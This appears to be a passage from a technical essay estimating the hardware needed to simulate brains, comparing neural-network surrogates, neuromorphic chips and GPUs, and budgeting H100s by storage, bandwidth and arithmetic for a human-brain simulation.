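Oláh and colleagues tried five network designs on a simple spiking neuron. Four predicted only the average voltage and never produced a spike. The fifth, which combines convolutional and recurrent layers, predicts the voltage one millisecond ahead from the previous 64 milliseconds of voltage and synaptic input. They then trained this design on a detailed layer 5 pyramidal cell and compared it with the simulator NEURON. The table shows how long each takes to simulate a tenth of a second of activity in unconnected cells, not counting the time NEURON can take to bring a cell to a steady state first. Some figures for the larger groups of cells are extrapolated.

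| Cells | NEURON, conventional processor | Surrogate, conventional processor | Surrogate, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 186 s | 4.7 s | 1.0 s |
| 50 | 5,800 s | 14 s | 1.2 s |
| 5,000 | 628,000 s | 901 s | 12 s |

With 50 cells, the surrogate was about 400 times as fast as NEURON on a conventional processor, and a GPU sped it up another 12-fold. The advantage grows with the number of cells because the surrogate processes them together. The surrogate simulated a quarter of a second of activity in 150 connected cells in 21 seconds, while NEURON took almost 55 hours for 150 unconnected cells. Oláh and colleagues used the extra speed to study Rett syndrome, a developmental disorder. They tested 2,500 combinations of connection density and synaptic strength, which by their estimate took about a quarter of the time NEURON needed for one run.

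These speedups are partly due to a slow baseline. One core of the Intel processor that Cremonesi and Schürmann studied would need about half a second, by their prediction, to simulate a detailed neuron for a tenth of a second. NEURON took 186 seconds here. The neuron models differ, but probably not enough to explain a 400-fold gap. For each simulated second, Jaxley, which solves the equations on a GPU, took about 0.05 seconds per neuron in a test with 2,000 neurons, and the surrogate took about 0.024 seconds per neuron with 5,000. The cells and GPUs differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a surrogate of this size may be only about twice as fast as a good GPU program for the equations.

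It is also much less accurate. When Oláh and colleagues gave the network the true voltages up to each moment, its predictions for the next millisecond were nearly perfect, with a correlation of 0.999. In a real simulation, the network has to work from its own earlier predictions, and errors build up. There, only 68% of the spikes it predicted were correct, and it missed a third of the real ones.

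In a network, each false or missing spike also changes the input to other cells. The 150-cell comparison can't measure this effect, because the cells in NEURON were not connected. Carlsmith cites a simulation in which changing one spike among millions completely reorganised the network's activity within half a second. If real circuits are that sensitive, even an excellent surrogate will soon stop matching the original spike for spike, and researchers would have to compare firing rates and other statistics instead.

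Ghafourpour and colleagues report better accuracy on an easier task. Their surrogate is a neural operator, a network that maps a whole input curve to a whole output curve instead of computing the voltage one step at a time. It made 10,000 predictions about 1,940 times as fast as an equation solver when both ran one prediction at a time, and 3,640 times as fast when the surrogate ran in batches of five. Across the three cell types, its errors were 1.7 to 2.7% in voltage and 12 to 19% in the number of spikes. The equations differed from recordings of real cells by 35 to 50% in the number of spikes, so they caused more of the total error than the surrogate did.

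But the surrogate has so far handled only constant injected currents. To replace a neuron in a network, it would have to handle thousands of irregular synaptic inputs. It is also least reliable near the firing threshold, where it predicted no spikes in about 9% of the cases in which the cell fired.

### The cost of spike delivery

A surrogate neuron replaces the calculation of voltages and channels, but the program must still deliver each spike to thousands of other neurons. Oláh and colleagues do this by multiplying one matrix by the activity of all the cells at once, and say that connectivity therefore doesn't affect the speed. That is reasonable for 150 cells, whose matrix has 22,500 entries, but the matrix for a human brain would be far too large.

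Spike delivery takes up a larger share of the work as the neurons become faster to simulate. Suppose that each neuron receives 16,000 synaptic events per second, the maximum in Beniaguev and colleagues' data, and that each event moves 73 bytes, as in the earlier estimate for a GPU. Delivering spikes would then use 0.004% of the H100's memory bandwidth when it solves the equations for 108 neurons, 0.7% when it runs 20,000 seven-layer surrogates, and about 11% when it runs 330,000 Branch-ELM neurons. If the network is spread across many GPUs, they must also exchange spikes as often as before, with less computing in between to hide the delay.

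Surrogates are therefore most useful for detailed neurons. They save little time for an integrate-and-fire neuron, because most of the simulation time already goes into delivering spikes. Even for a somewhat more complex point neuron with Hodgkin–Huxley channels, Oláh and colleagues found that NEURON simulated a single cell slightly faster than the surrogate did on a GPU. The surrogate was faster only when it processed many cells together.

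### Replacing a whole circuit

A network can also learn the behaviour of an entire circuit, which removes the work of calculating and delivering the spikes inside it. Researchers have had some success with the retina, where they can control the light that enters and record the spikes that leave. In one example Carlsmith collected, a three-layer convolutional network predicted the responses of a salamander's retinal output cells to natural images with a correlation above 0.7. The cells' own responses to repeated images had a reliability of about 0.8, so the network was close to the best possible score. Such networks can still require substantial arithmetic. Carlsmith estimates that they, including the one by Beniaguev and colleagues, need about 10⁷ to 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per cell.

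Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to the visual cortex of mice. They recorded the activity of many thousands of neurons while the animals watched natural videos, and trained one large network to predict each neuron's response to a video. The trained network needed only a little extra data to predict the responses of neurons in a new mouse. It also predicted responses to kinds of images it was not trained on, such as noise patterns and moving dots, which is stronger evidence than accurate predictions for more natural videos. However, the network predicts only how neurons respond to what an animal sees, and does not predict how the brain's activity would continue by itself.

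ZAPBench, a benchmark released in 2025, tests this harder task with recordings of more than 70,000 neurons across the whole brain of a larval zebrafish. Models must predict roughly the next 30 seconds of activity from earlier activity. The first models did better than simple baselines, such as assuming that each neuron stays at its recent average, but left considerable room for improvement. The microscope captured the whole brain only about once per second, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can predict individual spikes.

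### New conditions and internal causes

A surrogate may fail on cases unlike its training data. Ghafourpour and colleagues tested theirs on two cells left out of its training data. The voltage error was still only 7.9%, but the error in the number of spikes rose from 19% to 53%, which is larger than the 42.5% difference between the equations and real cells of this type. A surrogate can therefore have a low average voltage error and still be seriously wrong about when a neuron fires. The researchers say their surrogate does not replace detailed simulators.

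Equations also make it easier to study changes to the cell. To simulate a drug that blocks a potassium channel, a modeller can lower one number in the equations. A surrogate has no such number unless its designers included it as an input. Oláh and colleagues shifted the voltage at which a potassium channel opens, then retrained only the upper layers of their network in ten minutes. But the training data for the altered cell came from the equations, so the surrogate could not have predicted the effect of the change on its own.

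Some surrogates can reproduce part of what happens inside a cell. Oláh and colleagues also trained theirs to predict the sodium and potassium currents of a simple neuron, and the voltage and calcium currents at two places in the dendrites of a detailed one. But these are additional outputs, and the predicted currents do not cause the predicted spikes. Spieler and colleagues say that the ELM neuron cannot explain a cell's mechanisms the way a biophysical model can.

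Whether a brain model made of surrogates could be an emulation depends on the level of detail. If each surrogate stands for one neuron and the wiring follows a real brain, the model can show which neurons caused another to fire, but not which channels were responsible. A network trained only to predict a circuit's activity may not represent the connections between neurons, so it might have no way to simulate cutting one. Researchers are mapping the synapses of the same zebrafish that ZAPBench uses, which will let them test whether knowing the wiring improves the predictions.

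## Would other hardware suit brain simulation better?

A surrogate changes the program to suit the chip, but engineers have also built chips, called neuromorphic chips, to suit spiking neurons. These remove several of the obstacles that slow GPUs. But in the best-controlled comparison so far, ordinary GPUs beat the one neuromorphic chip that ran the full model, and a set of AI processors with large on-chip memories holds the speed record.

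### What neuromorphic chips change

Most neuromorphic chips have many small cores, each with its own memory for a few hundred or thousand neurons and their incoming synapses. A core can add a weight to any address in this memory directly, whereas a GPU has to fetch a whole block of neighbouring bytes from main memory to do so. All the cores can use their memories at once, so their bandwidths add up. Hala Point, a neuromorphic machine that Intel (2024) built for Sandia National Laboratories, has a total memory bandwidth of 16 petabytes per second, as much as the main memories of about 4,800 H100s, and draws at most 2,600 watts. But its 1,152 chips have only about 36 gigabytes of on-chip memory between them, less than half the main memory of one H100.

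Neuromorphic machines also have networks designed for very short messages. In the SpiNNaker 2 chip, a spike travels as a 40-bit packet that identifies the neuron that fired (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026, *The SpiNNaker2 chip*). Routers copy the packet wherever its path branches, so the sender transmits it once however many chips it has to reach. CerebroSim, by contrast, had to combine its spikes into larger messages to use LineShine's network well.

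The chips deliver spikes only when neurons fire, but most of them still update every neuron at every time step. In SpiNNaker 2, a timer wakes all the cores at the start of each step, and they then deliver spikes and update neurons much as a GPU or a conventional processor would. The chip saves energy because it uses little power when there is little to do. It uses 0.24 watts with all cores asleep, compared with 0.42 watts when they are all working in low-power mode.

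### SpiNNaker 2 and Loihi 2

SpiNNaker 2 has 152 simple processor cores with 128 kilobytes of memory each. Its neuron models are ordinary software, so the chip can run any equations a programmer can write, and it handles 32-bit floating-point numbers in hardware. With one-millisecond time steps, it can simulate 150,000 neurons and process 1.8 billion synaptic events per second.

The cortical microcircuit has only about half that many neurons, but its synapses would fill the memory of more than 100 chips, at the seven bytes per synapse that Schöfmann and colleagues achieved on other hardware. Each chip can connect to as much as eight gigabytes of external memory, but the software for spiking networks cannot use it yet. A machine in Dresden has 35,000 of the chips, with five million cores in total, and its developers are still writing the software to run large models on it.

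Intel's Loihi 2, the chip in Hala Point, has dedicated circuits for neurons and synapses. These circuits let the chip hold up to a million neurons in a smaller area than SpiNNaker 2, but make it less flexible. Programmers can define their own neuron models in short programs, using whole-number arithmetic with a fixed scale instead of floating-point numbers. The chip supports only certain families of learning rules.

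Intel gives Hala Point's capacity as 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, or about 111 synapses per neuron. The microcircuit has 3,880 per neuron, and at that density 128 billion synapses would be enough for only 33 million neurons. Even the synapse total looks optimistic for a brain model. Hala Point has 36 gigabytes of memory, about a quarter of a byte per synapse, so Intel is presumably assuming that many connections share a stored weight. Intel says that Hala Point "is not intended for neuroscience modeling".

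### BrainScaleS, an analogue machine

BrainScaleS-1, developed at Heidelberg University, represents each neuron with an electrical circuit whose voltage follows the same equation as the model, so it does not have to calculate the equations in time steps. The circuits respond much faster than living cells, and the machine typically runs 10,000 times faster than real time, whatever the size of the network.

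One machine is a silicon disc 20 centimetres wide, with about 200,000 neuron circuits and 43 million synapses. Joining several circuits into one neuron allows it up to 14,000 inputs, but leaves fewer neurons. In *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware*, Schmidt, Grübl and colleagues (2024) had to shrink the cortical microcircuit to 7,712 neurons and 2.4 million synapses, a tenth of its neurons and less than 1% of its synapses. They strengthened the remaining synapses to make up for the missing input.

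They also had to change the model's equations. The circuits implement only one type of neuron, an integrate-and-fire model with extra terms. Their synapses are all conductance-based, while the original model's are current-based. Synaptic effects had to last longer than in the original, and no two circuits behave exactly alike. The shrunken model's firing rates were still similar to those in a conventional simulation with the same changes.

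BrainScaleS is most useful for long experiments. It simulated more than a year of the shrunken microcircuit's activity in 53 minutes. Ten seconds of activity take a millisecond to run, but changing the weights and inputs for each run brings the total to about ten seconds, so for short runs the machine is no faster than real time. Schmidt and colleagues expect its advantage to grow in models that learn, because each synapse has its own learning circuit. That would help researchers study processes too slow for large digital simulations to cover, provided a very small network is enough.

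### One model on many machines

Senk and colleagues collected results for the full microcircuit from 2018 to 2023, all from runs that had to reproduce the firing statistics of a reference simulation. The table shows some of these results and two later ones. *NeuroRing* (2026) reports the figures for a single FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The last row comes from Schöfmann and colleagues. A nanojoule is 10⁻⁹ joules.

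| Year | Hardware | Slowdown factor | Nanojoules per synaptic event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 12 computers with Intel processors | 2.5 | 9,900 |
| 2018 | SpiNNaker | 20 | 4,400 |
| 2018 | NVIDIA V100 GPU | 1.8 | 470 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, new software | 1.0 | 600 |
| 2022 | One computer with two AMD processors | 0.67 | 330 |
| 2022 | 345 FPGAs | 0.25 | 284 |
| 2023 | NVIDIA RTX 4090 GPU | 0.27 | 74 |
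| 2023 | 35 FPGAs | 0.05 | 48 |
| 2024 | One FPGA | 0.79 | 21 |
| 2026 | Four Graphcore IPUs | 0.044 | – |

Conventional chips clearly beat SpiNNaker, the predecessor of SpiNNaker 2. In 2018 a single GPU was 11 times as fast and used about a ninth of the energy. SpiNNaker's designers had built it for steps of one millisecond, but the microcircuit needs steps of 0.1 milliseconds to be accurate. In 2019 better software made the same chips 20 times as fast, mainly by dividing the processing of spikes among more cores. SpiNNaker then ran in real time, but still used more energy than the GPU had. By 2022 an ordinary server was faster than SpiNNaker and used about half as much energy, and by 2023 a GPU made for video games was almost four times as fast as SpiNNaker and used an eighth of the energy.

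SpiNNaker was at a disadvantage because it used much older manufacturing technology, with a feature size of 130 nanometres compared with 5 for the RTX 4090. Senk and colleagues assume that the slowdown factor falls with the square of the feature size, because halving the feature size quadruples the number of transistors on a chip. By this rule, SpiNNaker and the FPGA systems have better designs than conventional chips, and on newer technology they could plausibly run the microcircuit 100 times faster than real time. Conventional chips would have difficulty reaching even ten times real time.

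This projection is uncertain, since Senk and colleagues note that smaller transistors no longer bring all the gains they once did. Their comparison also has no results for SpiNNaker 2 or Loihi 2. A researcher choosing a machine today has to compare existing chips, and GPUs sell in such large numbers that their makers can afford the newest technology. We would expect this advantage from Hooker's account of the hardware lottery.

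The fastest result came from IPUs, which Graphcore designed for AI, without special circuits for spikes. Schöfmann and colleagues used them to run the model 22.7 times faster than real time, 11% faster than the previous record. They say the model benefits above all from keeping data close to the cores. For this model, then, having memory beside each core seems to matter more than having dedicated neuron circuits. But the approach is hard to scale up. If 300 million synapses need four IPUs, 100 trillion would need about 1.3 million.

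Senk and colleagues see a machine 100 times faster than real time as the next milestone, because learning takes minutes or hours and researchers often need one result before they can plan the next experiment. At that speed, each simulated step of 0.1 milliseconds would have to finish in one microsecond. Sending even a short message between computers takes about half a microsecond on a modern network and five on an older one. GPUs have another limit. Starting GeNN's four subprograms takes ten microseconds per step, which caps its speed at about ten times real time.

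The benchmark also leaves out some of the difficulty of simulating a brain. Its synapses never change, so the 345 FPGAs could use procedural connectivity, which would not work for a network that learns. The published figures exclude the time and energy needed to set up the network. The accuracy test is lenient, because a program can replace all the weights between two populations with their average and still get the same correlations. The energy figures are also less certain than the speeds. The first estimate for the FPGAs, based on data sheets, was 783 nanojoules, but Senk and colleagues later measured 284.

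Even the lowest figure, 21 nanojoules, is at least 27,000 times the upper estimate of 760 femtojoules for a synaptic event in living tissue.

### A fly brain and a worm on Loihi 2

The microcircuit's random wiring is fairly uniform. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) tried a harder case, a model based on the measured wiring of a whole fruit-fly brain. It has about 140,000 integrate-and-fire neurons and 50 million synapses, reduced to 15 million connections by merging synapses that link the same two neurons.

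Most of the neurons have modest numbers of connections, but one receives 10,356. Each Loihi 2 core has only 128 kilobytes of memory for synapses, and at first the most connected neurons did not fit on any core. Many connections to a neuron have the same weight, so Wang and colleagues stored each distinct weight once and let all the sending neurons that needed it share the entry. This reduced the largest number of inputs stored for any neuron from 10,356 to 165, and the whole brain fitted on 12 chips.

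The method has two drawbacks. A neuron that fires must send a separate message to every target, although Loihi 2 handles short messages well. The weights must also stay fixed, because connections that changed through learning would soon need their own entries. Even with this compression, each chip held about 11,500 neurons, around 1% of Loihi 2's stated maximum. All of Hala Point could hold 96 such brains, or about 13 million neurons.

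The limited precision caused small errors. Weights in the model range from −2,405 to 1,897, but the researchers stored them in nine bits, which can represent only −256 to 255, so they clipped 1,091 weights. These were a tiny share of the total, but clipping them made some neurons fire more often than in the original model.

The speedup depended heavily on how active the simulated brain was. The table compares Loihi 2 with Brian 2, a widely used simulator for conventional computers. In the first test, simulating sugar on the fly's taste neurons activated only about 0.3% of the brain. In the other tests, every neuron fired at a set average rate.

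| Activity | Brian 2 | Loihi 2, steps of 0.1 ms | Loihi 2, steps of 1 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar test | 4.4 s | 0.054 s | 0.012 s |
| 1 spike per second | 10.1 s | 0.28 s | 0.18 s |
| 10 spikes per second | 11.5 s | 1.7 s | 1.4 s |
| 40 spikes per second | 14.0 s | 5.8 s | 4.8 s |

All times are for one simulated second. The highest speedup, about 350 times, required both very sparse activity and the longer time step. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, the speedup was 82 times in the sugar test and only 2.4 times at the highest firing rate.

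These tests did not include a GPU, which would probably have narrowed the gap. If a GPU program needed ten microseconds per step to start its subprograms, as GeNN does for the microcircuit, the sugar test would take at least 0.1 seconds with the shorter steps. Loihi 2 would then be about twice as fast instead of 82 times. At 40 spikes per second, the GPU might well be faster. The 12 Loihi 2 chips delivered about 100 million spikes per second across the merged connections, while the RTX 4090 processed about 3.5 billion synaptic events per second in the microcircuit, though the comparison is rough because the networks differ. Wang and colleagues suggest a hybrid machine, with neuromorphic chips for quiet regions such as the cortex and conventional chips for regions that fire a lot.

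Rosen, Gaurav and Yi (2026) report an even larger speedup for a much smaller model in *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi*. They ran models of up to 302 neurons, the full nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, on one Loihi 2 chip. The models ran 514 to 1,211 times as fast as in NEURON and used a little over half the power. NEURON is a slow baseline for such simple cells, as the surrogate tests also suggested. The network is so small that the program could describe its wiring as a full matrix of 302 × 302 weights, so the test is little evidence of how the chip handles sparse connections. Rosen and colleagues wrote their software because standard neuroscience models were difficult to run on Loihi 2, and they see fragmented software as a major reason few neuroscientists use neuromorphic chips.

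The time and energy needed to move data on and off a chip can also cancel much of its advantage. In *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026), one SpiNNaker 2 chip computed each step of a small network 100 to 1,000 times as fast as a consumer GPU or an older desktop processor. The advantage shrank when the tests included the time and energy used for communication. Communicating with the SpiNNaker 2 chip took 10 to 100 times as much energy as communicating with the other two.

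### The chip reported as 478 times faster than a GPU

In July 2026 a team led by Peking University announced a chip that reconstructs the folded surface of the cortex as a three-dimensional mesh, for uses such as surgical navigation. The chip did not simulate any brain activity. According to Chik (2026), in *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’*, it can model complex brain structures in real time. Peking University's *PKU-led research team develops world’s first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026) made an even bolder claim in its title.

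*A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors* (2026) describes a method in which a trained artificial network works out how a surface should deform, and an equation solver applies the deformation in small steps. The phase-change memristor chip was 50 to 478 times as fast at this task as an NVIDIA A100, a GPU from 2020. These figures come partly from measurements of the hardware and partly from simulations of it.

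The chip performs calculations inside its memory. In a typical design of this kind, each weight is the conductance G of a tiny device at the crossing of two wires. Applying a voltage V to one wire sends a current G × V into the other, where the currents from all the devices add up. The output current is therefore the weighted sum used in an artificial neuron, and the weights stay in place throughout the calculation.

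Such a grid has a device at every crossing, so it works best for dense matrices. In a brain simulation, it would waste devices on missing synapses, just as a full matrix wastes entries on them. Designers could use many small grids for densely connected groups of neurons, but the chip would still need a network to carry spikes between them. In-memory computing therefore suits artificial networks, including surrogate neurons, better than it suits the brain's sparse wiring.

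### Where mainstream chips are heading

Most brain simulations will probably keep running on chips made for other purposes, so how those chips develop matters too. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami et al., 2024) estimates that over two decades, the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware grew by a factor of about 3 every two years, memory bandwidth by 1.6, and the bandwidth of links between chips by 1.4. At those rates, after ten years arithmetic is about 240 times as fast, memory about 10 times and links about 5 times.

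A simulation limited by memory bandwidth would therefore run about ten times as fast after a decade, while its utilisation would fall to a twenty-third of its earlier level. CerebroSim's utilisation would fall from 1.1% to about 0.05%, even though the program was no worse. Simulations limited by the links between chips would improve by only half as much, and those limited by latency might improve even less.

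Memory bandwidth has recently grown faster than this trend. It increased 5.7-fold from the H100 in 2022 to the Rubin GPU in 2026, while the trend predicts a 2.6-fold increase. Over the same period, the speed of 16-bit arithmetic increased about fourfold. Bandwidth limits how fast language models generate text, as it limits much of brain simulation, so chip makers have a commercial reason to improve it.

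Much of the recent growth in GPUs' arithmetic speed comes from shorter number formats. Rubin's peak speed with 4-bit numbers is about 17 times the H100's with 8-bit numbers, the shortest floating-point format that the H100's tensor cores support. With 64-bit numbers, Rubin's ordinary arithmetic units are no faster than the H100's.

NEST, like many scientific programs, uses 64-bit numbers. Memory bandwidth still limits brain simulations more than the lack of progress in 64-bit arithmetic does, because they do so little arithmetic on each byte. At 0.27 FLOP per byte, the figure for a detailed neuron, Rubin's full bandwidth allows about 5 trillion FLOP/s, which is 16% of its 64-bit peak but only 0.015% of its 4-bit peak. 64-bit numbers slow these simulations mainly by using more bandwidth. A program that kept its data in on-chip memory could do more arithmetic per second, and might then reach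 the 64-bit limit.

Storing numbers in too few bits can make a simulation wrong. The integrate-and-fire neuron from the first section has a resting voltage of −65 millivolts and a threshold of −50. With a steady input of 16 millivolts, it should fire after about 28 milliseconds. But near −50, neighbouring values in the standard 16-bit format are about 0.03 millivolts apart. As the voltage approaches the threshold, its change in each 0.1-millisecond step drops below half that gap and the computer rounds it away, so the voltage stays at about −50.6 millivolts and the neuron never fires.

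Programmers can avoid this particular failure by storing the voltage as its distance from rest, because the format represents smaller numbers more finely. SpiNNaker 2 also has circuits for stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average. Small changes then add up over many steps instead of disappearing.

Larger memories help more directly. Zanichelli and colleagues name memory capacity and the links between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains, and a bigger memory eases both. At nine bytes per synapse, an H100 can store about 9 billion synapses, and a GPU with 288 gigabytes of memory can store 32 billion. The macaque visual cortex model has 24.2 billion synapses, so it would fit on one of these larger GPUs, and no spikes would have to be sent between GPUs.

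But fitting the model on one chip would not necessarily make it run faster. The macaque model's spike buffers would take about a gigabyte even with only 60 slots per neuron. That is far more than the H100's shared cache can hold, so most of the scattered additions would have to go to main memory. Thirty-two GPUs, each simulating one area, could keep most of their buffers in cache and would have 32 times the bandwidth of one.

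## How much computing does a human brain simulation need once memory and communication are counted?

Most published estimates of the computing needed to simulate a human brain count only arithmetic. But other resources usually limit brain simulations on current chips, so an arithmetic count is a poor guide to how many machines to buy. Simulating a human brain with simple point neurons would take fewer than 100 H100s for the arithmetic, but about 10,000 to store the synapses.

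### Estimates of the arithmetic

The widest range comes from a 2008 report by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, which estimated the requirements for emulating a brain at different levels of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues give the report's storage range as 5 × 10¹⁵ to 1.12 × 10²⁸ bits, alongside the 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s from the first section. Even at the low end, counting only arithmetic can mislead, because the ordinary units of 15 H100s can do 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but 5 × 10¹⁵ bits would fill the memory of about 7,800 H100s.

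AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists the three levels of detail that participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop considered most plausible. A network of spiking neurons would need 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, a model of the cells' electrical behaviour 10²², and a model that includes their chemistry 10²⁵. Supercomputers reached 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in the 2020s.

Carlsmith found it plausible that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's abilities. This range comes from multiplying 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses by 0.1 to 1 spike per second and 1 to 100 FLOP per synaptic event. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough, and less than 10% likely that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s would be needed.

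He compared this with estimates from other methods. One method starts with the computing that artificial networks need to approximate the function of a part of the brain they can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales it up to the whole brain. He gave this method less weight because the retina may not be typical of the brain.

Another method uses the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit on its computing. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If each operation erases at least one bit, the brain cannot do more operations per second than that. Carlsmith thought the computing required was unlikely to exceed this limit, though he did not consider the argument conclusive.

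AI Impacts also tried to measure the brain in traversed edges per second (TEPS). In the TEPS benchmark, a computer follows the links, or edges, of a very large network from one point to the next. This resembles delivering spikes, because the computer does little arithmetic and reads from scattered places in memory. Eight supercomputers traversed about one to two billion edges per second for every trillion FLOP/s. If a synaptic event counts as one edge, simulating a brain with 10¹⁴ events per second would take a machine with 5 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

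That is 500 to 1,000 times the single addition the simulation has to do per event. The TEPS figure describes the size of the machine rather than the arithmetic in the program, so it partly accounts for memory and communication. But AI Impacts (2015) used the supercomputers of the time, and arithmetic has since become faster relative to memory, so a current machine would probably need more FLOP/s to follow the same number of edges.

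### Time-driven and event-driven estimates

*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a web summary of a report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), estimates that simulating a human brain requires about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and one to three petabytes of memory. The full report considers two models. The simpler one has integrate-and-fire neurons whose synapses act gradually. The other has Hodgkin–Huxley neurons with five compartments and Tsodyks–Markram synapses, which weaken when used repeatedly. Neither model includes long-term learning, so neither can form new memories.

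Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* estimates that simulating a human brain with even the simplest neurons would require 20,000 GPUs. Each GPU would have to do 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which an H100 can reach only with its tensor cores. The simulation would take about 150,000 H100s if they used their ordinary units instead. The memory requirement of 50 to 150 gigabytes per GPU fits the estimate better. Schons also expects the GPUs to spend most of their time moving data.

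The operation counts are uncertain. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, says a digital neuron and its synapses usually need one to ten million operations per second. For 86 billion neurons, that is about 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations per second, or 1% to 10% of the 10¹⁹ in the web summary.

The essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) examines the five-compartment model in more detail. The AI model Claude wrote most of the essay's technical appendix, which describes its figures as rough, but the operation counts are easy to follow. In a time-driven program, a Tsodyks–Markram synapse takes about 8 FLOP per step, or 80,000 FLOP per second with steps of 0.1 milliseconds. With 170 trillion synapses, the total is 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and neurons account for only 2% of that.

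An event-driven program can skip most of this work. Between spikes, the synapse's three variables change exponentially, so the program can calculate their new values in a single step when the next spike arrives. Each update takes three exponentials at about 25 FLOP each, plus about 18 other operations. If the neuron fires once per second, the synapse needs about 100 FLOP per second instead of 80,000.

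The neurons still need updating at every step, which takes 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, so the total falls by a factor of only about 44. Zanichelli and colleagues report a reduction of several orders of magnitude for the same kind of model, but these figures don't support that.

The table converts the main estimates into H100s, counting only arithmetic and assuming that the ordinary units run at full speed.

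| Estimate | FLOP/s | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, matching human abilities | 10¹³–10¹⁷ | 1–1,500 |
| AI Impacts' TEPS ratio, 10¹⁴ events per second | 5 × 10¹⁶–10¹⁷ | 750–1,500 |
| Five-compartment neurons, event-driven synapses | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 4,800 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking network | 10¹⁸ | 15,000 |
| Five-compartment neurons, time-driven synapses | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 209,000 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical behaviour of cells | 10²² | 150 million |

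Zanichelli and colleagues consider it feasible to simulate a human brain on a cluster like xAI's Colossus, whose 100,000 H100s have a combined peak of about 10²⁰ FLOP/s. According to the essay, that peak comes from the tensor cores, which a brain simulation can hardly use. The cluster's ordinary units can do 6.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers, about half of what the time-driven model needs.

### A budget for point neurons

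The number of machines depends on whichever resource runs out first:

machines needed = the largest value, over all resources, of demand ÷ (capacity of one machine × achievable share)

The achievable share is the part of a machine's stated capacity that the program manages to use. For arithmetic, it is the utilisation.

Consider a model with 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses with fixed weights. Each synapse takes up 8 bytes, each neuron fires once per second on average, and the simulation runs in real time on H100s. With an achievable share of 100%, the synapses need

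storage: 800 TB ÷ 80 GB = 10,000 GPUs

bandwidth: 800 TB/s ÷ 3.35 TB/s = 240 GPUs

arithmetic: 10¹⁴ FLOP/s ÷ (67 × 10¹² FLOP/s) = 1.5 GPUs

An H100 can read its entire memory 42 times per second, but this simulation needs to read each synapse only once per second. Storing the synapses therefore requires 42 times as many GPUs as reading them.

The bandwidth figure is too low because it covers only reading the synapses. The program must also add each weight to a buffer slot, and these slots are scattered across memory. If the GPU has to read and write back a 32-byte block for each addition, a synaptic event moves 72 bytes instead of 8, and the simulation needs the bandwidth of about 2,150 GPUs.

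Neuron updates need even more memory bandwidth than synaptic events. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, there are 8.6 × 10¹⁴ updates per second. At six operations per update, 77 GPUs could handle the arithmetic, but moving 20 bytes per update takes the bandwidth of 5,100. Updates need more bandwidth because each neuron in this model is updated 10,000 times per second, which moves 200 kilobytes, but receives only about 1,160 synaptic events, which move 84 kilobytes.

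Spike delivery and neuron updates share the same memory, so together they need the full bandwidth of about 7,300 GPUs. Storage remains the limit only if the program can use at least 73% of the available bandwidth. At 50%, the simulation would need about 14,600 GPUs to run in real time.

These results are sensitive to the assumptions:

- With a time step of one millisecond, neuron updates need a tenth of the bandwidth, and the total falls to about 2,700 GPUs.
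- At 0.1 spikes per second, the bandwidth requirement is 5,300 GPUs, and at 10 spikes per second it is 26,600. It overtakes storage at about 2.3 spikes per second.
- At the 25 bytes per synapse that the GPU version of NEST uses, storage needs about 31,000 GPUs. With 10¹⁵ synapses of 8 bytes, it needs 100,000.
- The longest delay in Feng and colleagues' model is 354 steps. With one four-byte slot per step for every neuron, the spike buffers would fill another 1,500 GPUs.

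At two dollars per GPU-hour, the price the essay assumes, 10,000 H100s cost $20,000 for each hour of simulated activity.

### More detailed models

The next table applies the rule to other models, again with 10¹⁴ synapses, one spike per second, steps of 0.1 milliseconds and an achievable share of 100%. The five-compartment neurons have four variables per compartment, as in the Hodgkin–Huxley model. Each fixed synapse takes up 8 bytes, and each Tsodyks–Markram synapse takes up 16. In the time-driven rows, the program reads every synapse at every step.

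| Model | H100s for storage | H100s for arithmetic | H100s for bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point neurons, fixed synapses, event-driven | 10,000 | 80 | 7,300 |
| Point neurons, fixed synapses, time-driven | 10,000 | 15,000 | 2.4 million |
| Five-compartment neurons, fixed synapses, event-driven | 10,000 | 4,400 | 43,000 |
| Five-compartment neurons, Tsodyks–Markram synapses, time-driven | 20,000 | 124,000 | 4.8 million |

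Time-driven synapses need an impractical amount of memory bandwidth. The program can read them in a fixed order, unlike event-driven ones, but it has to read each of them 10,000 times per second instead of once. The essay uses a larger number of synapses and reaches a similar result, with about nine million H100s needed for bandwidth compared with 209,000 for arithmetic.

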